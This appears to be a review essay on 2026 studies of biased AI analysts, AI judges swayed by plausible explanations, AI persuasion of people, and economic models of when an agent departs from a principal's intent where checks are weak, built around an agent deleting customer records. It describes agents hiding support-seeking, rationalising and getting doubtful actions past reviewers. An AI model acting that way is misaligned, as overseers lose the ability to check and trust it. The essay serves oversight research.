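Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. The agents ran on two of Anthropic's models, and none had been given a reason to prefer any answer. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it shrank about 4.6%. Both answers can be right, since dollar volume also depends on the share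 price. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers about volume.

After other AI agents commented on each report, 42% of the AI analysts changed a measure in response, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. The analysts then saw the five top-rated reports. Among those that ended up using the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, largely because they copied what they had seen. For trading volume, 87% of the analysts that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

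The agents also used a narrower range of approaches than experts consider reasonable. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study worked with relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have nudged the agents towards a trend.

### Analysts with a preference

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave some of their AI agents a preference about the result. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news hold more ideologically consistent views. The researchers fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, which removed one source of disagreement. They then varied the agent's persona, the part of its prompt that describes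 who it is and how it should approach the work. One of the five personas was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The fourth was told to search for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis, and the fifth was told to find support by any means and not disclose that it had done so.

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher for the fifth persona than for the doubter on television news, and 66 points higher on programming. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by the neutral, doubting and believing personas, but 53% and 57% of the runs by the two personas that searched for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues plot the remaining gap but do not give a figure for it. Merely believing or doubting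 the hypothesis made only a modest difference.

The fifth persona is an extreme case, because its instructions came close to asking for misconduct. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), the agents received only an opinion and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. One persona thought that immigration undermines support for the welfare state, and its opposite thought that it does not. Similar pairs covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its answer. Twenty agents for each of the eight personas produced 160 reports in total.

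The reviewers had to decide whether "a competent applied researcher could defend this analysis as one reasonable way" to answer the question, which is nearly the definition of a defensible reading. An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) across all four questions. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and 31 passed by majority. The AI reviewer passed the opposing personas' reports at similar rates, so the gap between the personas did not come from one side doing worse work.

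The personas still reached different and often opposite conclusions in the reports that passed. Miao and colleagues compared the results on immigration with those of 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey data and stated their own views. Both the teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The estimates of the two human camps differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and those of the agents by 2.0, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents' gap in statistical significance was almost nine times the human one.

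The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still disagreed, by 0.8 points. Since the data no longer favoured either side, this gap must have come from the agents' choices.

### How the divergence arises

The agents' logs record the search for a favourable reading. In the first round, the opposing personas got almost the same results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as each persona used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the final choice of one model out of a hundred widened the gap. Miao and colleagues call these two stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

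At one point, two agents with opposite views on immigration ran nearly identical analyses and found small negative effects. The agent that opposed immigration took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent that favoured immigration suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them. A neutral researcher could reasonably respond either way, but the agents were biased in deciding when a result needed another look.

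The personas also tended to use different measures. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country were much more likely to find a negative effect, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to find a positive one. The agents that favoured immigration had about twice the odds of using arrivals, and a reviewer has no grounds for rejecting either measure.

Reviewing for errors therefore does not lead to a single answer to "test whether X affects Y". It removes bad analyses, but many good ones remain, and they disagree. Choosing one of them introduces no error into the report. The reviewers in this study saw a summary of the final analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, but not the 99 models the agent had passed over. The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues could see the whole search, which may be one reason it rejected so many of the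 runs that searched for support. Those runs also had much blunter instructions, so we can't tell how much the extra access helped.

### When an opinion is not enough

Another experiment on the same immigration question casts doubt on how easily an opinion steers an agent. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent ran twenty times with neutral instructions and twenty times with a prompt stating that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates barely changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, differences that could be due to chance.

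Newer models may be harder to steer, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Miao and colleagues reminded each agent of its perspective in every round and made it pick a single result from a hundred. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide a biased choice of headline result, although their count of verdicts should have revealed one. Their result and the modest effect of belief that Bertran and colleagues found suggest that an opinion alone steers an agent only under some conditions.

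A direct request had a larger effect on one of the agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex went only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, so it was mostly drawing a different conclusion from similar numbers. With neutral instructions, it had cited a rule it set in advance in half of its conclusions, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. After the request, it did so in only two of 20. An agent that doesn't set a standard of evidence in advance can decide what counts as support after seeing the results, and a reviewer who checks only the calculations won't detect this.

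### Measuring how unusual an answer is

If many analyses pass review, a reader can at least ask where the reported one stands among them. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value, to measure this. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × min(share of accepted analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

A result in the middle of those from the accepted analyses has an m-value near 1. If only 1% of those analyses gave a result as low as the reported one, its m-value is 0.02. The more familiar p-value is how often a fixed analysis would give a result at least this extreme by chance if there were no real effect, while the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

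Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so the researchers estimate their distribution using a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral personas carry out many analyses and record all of them, and a reviewer removes the flawed ones. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses and cost about $100. Of those that remained, 71% found a negative effect and most of the rest found a positive one. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than who happened to answer the survey.

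Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting.

A result with a small m-value can still be correct, because the measure depends on which analyses the agents happen to try. A better analysis that none of them thought of could look extreme. This is a real possibility, since all 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study overlooked an approach that most human teams had used. A similar comparison could still be useful for the customer records. If a hundred agents with different priorities each proposed a defensible way to clear out the records, and only one proposal would delete as much as the plan the manager was reviewing, the manager would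 know to ask about that plan.

Gao and Xiao propose a different safeguard. One agent lists the choices open to an analyst, a second decides which are valid before any estimate exists, and the system then runs a large set of valid combinations. In two of the ten published studies they tested, no valid analysis supported the published conclusion with statistical significance. The highest level of support was 78%, for one outcome in another study. A compliance reviewer could similarly decide what "old" may mean before the agent reports how much storage each definition would free.

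*Inference after coding agents* (2026) suggests resetting the agent and rerunning it on resampled data, which is possible because an agent is a program. Researchers can then detect and correct for the effects of its search. This requires access to the agent, which a reader of its final report may not have.

### Whether stronger models have more room

All these studies show that a reviewer may accept a wide range of answers, but none was designed to test whether the range widens with capability. The closest evidence compares models of the same generation from the same maker. Bertran and colleagues report how often their auditor rejected analyses by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

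| Persona | Haiku 4.5 rejected | Sonnet 4.5 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts the hypothesis | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | 29% | 5% |
| Believes the hypothesis | 21% | 3% |
| Searches for support | 39% | 41% |
| Searches for support by any means | 32% | 48% |

Sonnet made far fewer serious mistakes when it had no instruction to search for support. If capability mainly helped a biased analyst get past review, Sonnet should also have done better in the last two rows, but it did slightly worse in one and much worse in the other. Perhaps it carried out the improper instructions more thoroughly, which gave the auditor more to object to. The auditor was also Sonnet 4.5, and it may have judged work from the same model differently. A rejection rate doesn't show how far the accepted results moved, which is what available latitude depends on.

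Gao and Xiao compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the larger Opus 4.6 under neutral instructions. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic, while every Opus agent used another. The stronger model was more uniform on this choice, as the counterargument might lead us to expect. But finance researchers accept both statistics, and Opus had no more information than Sonnet about which one the person asking had in mind. The Opus agents shared a habit, and one with a reason to prefer the other statistic could still have defended that choice.

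In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex both ran on leading models of their time and received the same data and the same request for favourable results, yet one supported the hypothesis in 90% of runs and the other in 25%. This difference suggests that capability is not the only thing that matters. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models from one family the same preference and the same number of tries, keep the reviewer fixed, and compare the range of results that pass review.

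## Writing justifications that the judge accepts

A better argument can make a reading defensible by persuading the judge to accept it. Suppose the agent in the customer records example proposes to delete the inactive accounts and writes only "these are old". The compliance reviewer says no. If the agent writes instead that nobody has used the accounts for a year, that data on former users is a liability in an audit, and that the manager complained about storage costs that morning, the same reviewer might say yes, even though the manager's words and intentions are the same in both cases.

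In the earlier formula for repeated tries, an agent that doubles its chance of convincing the judge by writing better justifications gains as much as one that doubles its chance of finding a favourable reading.

### Offering an interpretation of known facts

The reviewer may have already known about the complaint, but the agent suggested what it meant. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) built a mathematical theory of this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, the persuader cannot change the facts but can offer the listener a new way to interpret them. The listener adopts the new interpretation if it makes the known facts at least as likely as the listener's own interpretation did.

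Let *h* stand for the known facts, and let μ(*s*) be the probability that the listener gives to each possible situation *s* before considering those facts. An interpretation *m* states how likely the facts would be in each situation. The overall probability of the facts under *m* is

P(*h* | *m*) = Σ μ(*s*) × P(*h* | *s*, *m*)

The listener switches from the default interpretation *d* to *m* if P(*h* | *m*) ≥ P(*h* | *d*), and then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

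Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% probability that the manager wanted the inactive accounts deleted, and will approve the deletion if that probability reaches 50%. The manager is known to have complained about storage costs. The reviewer thinks a manager who wanted those accounts gone would complain 60% of the time, and any other manager 30% of the time. The agent can offer a different interpretation.

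| Interpretation | Chance of complaint if the manager wanted the accounts deleted | Chance of complaint if not | Overall chance of complaint | Resulting belief that the manager wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own | 60% | 30% | 36% | 33% |
| Agent overstates its case | 100% | 0% | 20% | Reviewer rejects the interpretation |
| Agent's best case | 100% | 20% | 36% | 56% |

The complaint alone raises the reviewer's belief that the manager wanted the accounts deleted to 33%, which is not enough for approval. If the agent argues that only a manager who wanted the deletion would complain about storage, that argument gives the complaint a 20% chance of occurring, and the reviewer's own view explains it better. The more modest claim, that such managers always complain and others sometimes do, explains the complaint as well as the reviewer's view does. Under the theory, the reviewer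 accepts the agent's explanation when there is a tie, so the reviewer now sees a 56% chance that the manager wanted the deletion, and approves it.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the persuader can raise the listener's belief in a situation to at most

μ(*s*) / P(*h* | *d*)

or to certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Here it is 0.20 / 0.36, or 56%. Nothing in the formula refers to the persuader's skill. A clumsy agent may overstate its case and fail, while a skilled one finds the interpretation that reaches the limit, but neither can exceed it. The limit depends on what the reviewer thought beforehand and how well the reviewer could already explain the facts.

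### When persuasion is strongest

A reviewer who finds the facts puzzling is the easiest to persuade. Suppose the reviewer learns that the hosting bill arrived that morning and that this manager complains about it every month. The complaint is now 90% likely whatever the manager wanted, and the limit falls to 0.20 / 0.90, or 22%. A lower starting probability also protects the reviewer. If it is 10% instead of 20%, and the reviewer keeps the original estimate of how likely the complaint was, the limit is 30%, so no argument about the complaint can win approval.

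Random events make persuasion easier, because even a correct explanation gives any particular run of them a low probability. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. All five had the same chance of success, so an investor should give the next startup a 57% chance. This true explanation gives the observed record a probability of only 1.7%. A persuader can instead say that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That false explanation raises the probability of the record to 8.3% and the forecast to 80%. Hearing the truth as well would not help the investor, because the false explanation fits the record better.

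More information can help a persuader if it is open to interpretation, but limits them if everyone reads it the same way. A retention policy stating that the company keeps inactive accounts for five years would defeat almost any argument for deleting them now. Three years of the manager's casual emails would give the agent more room to argue, since no simple explanation fits all of them and the agent could find a pattern that suits it. An agent with access to the company's files has both kinds of information and can choose which to discuss.

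In the theory, adding a second agent to argue the other side does not reliably solve the problem, because competition favours interpretations that make the facts unsurprising, and these barely change the listener's mind. If two lawyers argue over evidence that is entirely open to interpretation, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without that evidence. In the customer records example, the reviewer would return to its starting belief of 20% and refuse the deletion. This is the right result only because that starting belief was sound. If the manager really had wanted the accounts deleted, the debate would have cancelled out real evidence of it.

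The theory assumes that listeners cannot think of new interpretations themselves, and that they ignore the fact that the persuader can choose one after seeing the facts. Real reviewers do somewhat better on both counts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider listeners who demand a better fit from a persuader with a known bias. Demanding a better fit still leaves some room for misleading persuasion, and it makes the listener less responsive to evidence in general. A reviewer who required the agent's interpretation to make the complaint twice as likely would lower the limit from 56% to 28%, but would also reject an honest agent who had understood the manager correctly.

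### Plausible explanations and AI judges

AI models now do much of the reviewing of other models, so it matters how explanations affect them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge had to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to make things up. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

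On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without a justification and 29.7% of those given with an ordinary one, a fall of 12.7 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by 13.8 points. Arguments built with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, lowered it by 12.5 points, so they worked no better than ordinary justifications. The techniques that other models rated as most rhetorical were no more effective than the rest.

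The explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers, down from 23.3% to about 12%. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines tell a signal from noise. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *r* is the share of right answers it rejects, then

discriminability = z(*w*) − z(*r*)

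criterion = ½ [z(*w*) + z(*r*)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The first measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and the second measures how strict it is. Explanations made the judges less strict, lowering the criterion by about 0.4 on average, but did not clearly change discriminability. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed, because accuracy fell by less than two points.

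The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. But a judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a relevant, plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic text.

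The judges could correctly answer 93% of a separate set of easy questions themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. Knowing the answer therefore helped a great deal, but persuasive explanations still led the judges to accept more wrong answers.

These questions have correct answers that a judge can check against a picture. A reviewer deciding whether "old" can mean inactive has no such check and may rely more heavily on the explanation. This is a reason to expect effects at least as large in disputes about interpretation, though the study did not test this.

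### Persuading people

Studies of political persuasion offer the best evidence on whether more capable models are more persuasive to people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to almost 77,000 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They measured on a 100-point scale how far each conversation moved people's agreement with a position.

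Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points, or 1.8 among open models the researchers had given identical further training. But among models further trained by their developers, the link with size was not reliable. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

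The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A developer that rewards an agent whenever a reviewer approves its work applies similar selection, and could unintentionally make the agent's justifications more persuasive.

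Much of the difference came from how many factual claims a model made. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. For a newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise.

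In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of claims also explains AI's advantage over skilled people. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

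Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) complicate this account in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on more than 19,000 people. The instruction to use information raised the share of people Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that suggested concrete actions were more persuasive, but those with more sources and numbers were not. Claude models were the most persuasive in both of the study's experiments and Grok 4 was usually the least, although Grok 4 had roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult expert exam. High general ability therefore does not guarantee persuasiveness. Across a wider range of models, however, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation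 between the two.

The loss in accuracy may also be shrinking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and that 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. An agent like this could overwhelm a reviewer with true statements.

The people in these studies were mostly giving opinions on public policy, which is different from checking an agent's work. In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. This fading matters less for a reviewer who approves deleting accounts, because the accounts will be gone before the effect wears off.

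### The gap between author and judge

The premise that a more capable system gets more readings past the judge depends on the judge staying the same. If both improve, the set of defensible readings need not grow. In the earlier example, the agent's skill didn't change, but its best argument succeeded with a reviewer who found the complaint puzzling and failed once the reviewer knew about the hosting bill. Latitude therefore depends on the gap between the system's ability to make a case and the judge's ability to assess it.

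Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a small trained model's rationalisations could sway a judge of its own size but almost never swayed a stronger one. The results from Cai and colleagues show a similar but less clear pattern. This table gives the share of wrong answers that ten of their judges rejected.

| Judge | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Change in points |
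|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | −39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | −22.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | −17.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | −31.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3% | 28.4% | −4.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 55.4% | 38.5% | −16.9 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 46.9% | 21.9% | −25.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | −10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | +10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | +6.2 |

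The first eight are open models, and their rejection rate fell by about 20 points on average. In each of the three families, the largest model changed the least. Among the six proprietary judges, four became more lenient by 4 to 13 points, while the two in the table became stricter.

However, a judge that resists explanations can still judge poorly. Explanations affected the largest Qwen model much less than the smallest, but with explanations present, both rejected about the same share of wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro became equally strict when given generic text, so it seems to have paid little attention to the content of explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers in the main test, and explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of images.

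A judge of equal ability may also share the author's mistakes. In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the wrong answers and the explanations. As a judge, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers even without explanations, the lowest rate of all 14 models. It probably accepted its own errors because it was inclined to make them again. A company that uses one model both to clear out its records and to review that work could have the same problem.

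A stronger judge is therefore a sensible response to a more persuasive agent, but a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day may not want to pay for its best model to review each one. Cheaper measures help some judges. Cai and colleagues told ten judges to decide conservatively, which raised their average rejection of persuasively explained wrong answers by a quarter. Gemma 3-12B improved by almost 23 points, while InternVL3.5-8B got slightly worse. Withholding the explanation removes its influence, but it also led the judges to reject about twice as many correct answers.

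Human reviewers are harder to upgrade. People in the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. Knowing about the issue protected them a little, reducing AI's advantage over human persuaders from 7.0 points to 5.4. The AI models lost their edge when they had to write short messages slowly, so a company might give the reviewer a fairer chance by requiring an agent to justify its reading in fifty words. The company could also tell the reviewer about the agent's incentives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect, so the reviewer could see a note saying that the agent's training had rewarded it for freeing storage.

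A company also can't assume that AI judges and people will reject the same arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models, and the models' ratings of argument strength matched people's poorly. A judge that can check the outcome, for example by counting the accounts that would disappear, depends less on the agent's argument.

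### Lying and sincere rationalisation

An agent can win over a judge by lying, which means saying something that its own reasoning treats as false. For example, it might write that the manager approved the deletion by phone when no call took place. It can also rationalise sincerely. Its preference for freeing storage might affect how it weighs the evidence and lead it to conclude that the manager probably wanted the inactive accounts deleted. It then reports that conclusion and its reasons accurately. We can distinguish the two by comparing the reasoning that produced the action with the reasons the agent gave, without deciding whether an AI has beliefs in the full human sense.

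A reviewer can check a lie against the records. For example, the phone log may show no call, or the agent's private reasoning may contain the words "the manager never approved this". A sincere rationalisation, however, may contain no false statement. The accounts are inactive, the manager did complain, and data on former users can be a liability. The bias lies in how the agent weighed these facts and which others it left out. To decide whether the agent overrated the complaint, the reviewer must judge how much it should have counted, which is the question the reviewer needed help with.

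Reading the agent's private reasoning doesn't solve this, because the reviewer finds the same argument there. Asking the agent whether it is being honest doesn't help either, since it can truthfully say yes.

The persuasion research also suggests that lying does little to help an agent persuade. In one part of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information. The model made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Given the finding that ordinary explanations sway AI judges as much as deliberate persuasion does, an agent could get a doubtful reading approved without intending to deceive, and training it never to lie would not prevent this.

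Rationalisation is easier to detect across many cases than in one. The test with swapped payoffs described earlier works whether or not the agent is sincere, because it measures only whether the agent's interpretation follows its interests. Anthropic has measured biased reasoning in successive Claude models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) instead uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for motivated reasoning before and after the model writes out its thoughts. Probes could in principle catch a preference that never appears in the text, but they need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agent through a developer's service usually doesn't have.

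## Acting where the principal cannot check the result

A reviewer who can judge the result of an agent's work doesn't need to know whether the agent's reasons were sincere. If the manager in the customer records example opens the database and finds thousands of inactive accounts missing, the manager can object at once because that isn't what they wanted, however well the agent argued that "old" means dormant. An agent that expects its results to be checked this way has a reason to choose the intended reading before it acts.

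A principal who can't judge the result has to rely on the agent's account of it. The manager reads "old records cleared, storage freed" and has to decide whether that sounds right. A plausible explanation makes many judges more lenient towards wrong answers, so reading the account is a weak substitute for looking at the database.

### Why a result can escape a check

Sometimes the work requires expertise the principal lacks. If the agent deleted records that the payment system still refers to, a database engineer would notice the broken links, but the manager would see only a shorter table.

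Sometimes there is too much work to check. An agent might decide separately what to do with each of 400,000 records. A manager could judge any one of those decisions in a minute, but judging all of them would take more than three years of full-time work.

The effects can also appear late. Deleting the inactive accounts may look harmless until former customers try to log in next year, when the agent has moved on to other tasks and nobody remembers the instruction.

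Each problem needs a different remedy. An expert reviewer would spot the broken links but couldn't foresee which customers will return. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume but not with missing expertise. Greater capability can make all three problems more common, because people give a capable system harder work, more work and longer projects. But a company that gives a stronger agent the same small tasks can check them as easily as before.

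### When departing from the intended reading pays

Suppose that the agent has an end of its own, such as freeing storage. Let *g* be its gain from departing from the intended reading, *q* the chance of a check, *a* the chance that the judge accepts its justification, and *L* its loss if the judge rejects it. The agent suffers the loss only if a check takes place and the judge rejects the justification, so it departs when

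*g* > *q*(1 − *a*)*L*

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 10, if an agent faces a 50% chance of a check and a 20% chance that its explanation will be accepted, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. This exceeds its gain of 1, so it complies. If the chance of a check falls to 10% and the chance of acceptance rises to 60%, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than the gain, so it departs. The table also shows the results when only one of these probabilities changes.

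| Chance of a check (*q*) | Chance of acceptance (*a*) | Expected loss | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | Complies |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | Complies |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Departs |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Departs |

With these numbers, the fall in checking is enough on its own to change the agent's behaviour, but the better justification is not. A better justification does raise the share of tasks the company must check to keep the agent compliant, from more than 12.5% when *a* is 0.2 to more than 25% when *a* is 0.6.

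An AI agent has no salary to lose, so *L* might be a low score during training or the reversal of its work. If its training rewarded departures that the graders missed, the agent could also acquire a habit of departing wherever checks are weak, without calculating anything.

The condition does not apply to an agent with no goals of its own, because such an agent gains nothing by departing from what the manager meant. It acts on the reading it thinks the manager intended, even if nobody will ever check, though it can still be wrong about that intention.

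### Credence goods and real authority

Economists have studied similar problems in markets for expert services. A *credence good* is one whose buyers cannot tell, even after receiving it, whether it was what they needed. A patient whose tooth feels fine after a filling doesn't know whether it would have felt fine without one.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. The dentists recommended unnecessary treatment in 28% of the visits. Dentists with short waiting times, a sign of spare capacity, did so more often, as we'd expect if they had more to gain from extra work. But in the other 72% of visits the dentist did not overtreat, although the patient would probably never have found out. How often an agent takes advantage of a weak check depends on what the agent wants.

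Like the dentist, an AI agent both decides what the instruction requires and carries it out. If the agent reports that the audit required deleting the inactive accounts, the manager can't tell whether that was true, even if the audit succeeds. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes one remedy. If customers can verify which treatment they received, and the expert earns the same margin on every treatment, the expert has no reason to recommend the wrong one. For the customer records, this would mean rewarding the agent equally whichever reading it chooses, which removes *g* instead of raising the expected loss.

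A principal who keeps the right to decide can still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are reasonably close. In their model, the boss learns enough to choose with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The subordinate's proposal decides the matter when the subordinate is informed and the boss is not, which has probability

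(1 − *E*) × *e*

If the manager understands 50% of the choices about the database and the agent understands 60%, the agent has real authority over 30% of them. If a stronger agent takes on more technical work, so that the manager understands only 20% of the choices and the agent 90%, the agent has real authority over 72%. The manager still approves every plan and still has the same formal authority.

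Aghion and Tirole argued that the boss also gains from this loss of control, because a subordinate who is rarely overruled has more reason to look for good proposals. Delegating real authority to an AI agent can be worthwhile for a similar reason, since a manager who insisted on understanding every choice would get little help from the agent. But the benefit depends on how closely the agent's aims match the manager's, and the manager may have only the agent's reports to judge by.

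### When the agent knows more than the examiner

AI systems have begun to exceed the expertise of the people who check them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116. Redoing the work to check those answers could take up to about 50 days of expert time. It would also require several experts, since the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

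The researchers initially thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right in every such case. If the researchers had trusted the original solutions, they would have penalised Astra for correct answers.

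Mistaken rejections like these also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose that a judge who checks the work rejects the intended reading with probability *b*. Complying now carries an expected loss of *qbL*, so the agent departs when

*g* > *q*(1 − *a* − *b*)*L*

In the case where the agent first complied, with *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, a judge who never wrongly rejects an intended reading creates a deterrent of 4. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of intended readings, the deterrent falls to 2.5. If the judge rejects 80% of both intended and unintended readings, it falls to zero, and checking more often would not raise it. A strict judge deters the agent only if the judge can tell intended readings from unintended ones.

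The physicists could correct their mistakes by recalculating, but even their problems left some room for interpretation. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two prompts did not fully specify their conventions, and the grading key accepts every convention the agents used. Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involved some play on the terms in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues kept this problem because researchers sometimes have to bend a few rules to explain imprecise data.

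The other agents made mistakes that a non-expert could easily miss. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the prompt specified different data. A numerical answer exposed both errors, but a client who read only a fluent derivation might have accepted them.

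### Work that looks finished

Much office work has no numerical answer. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

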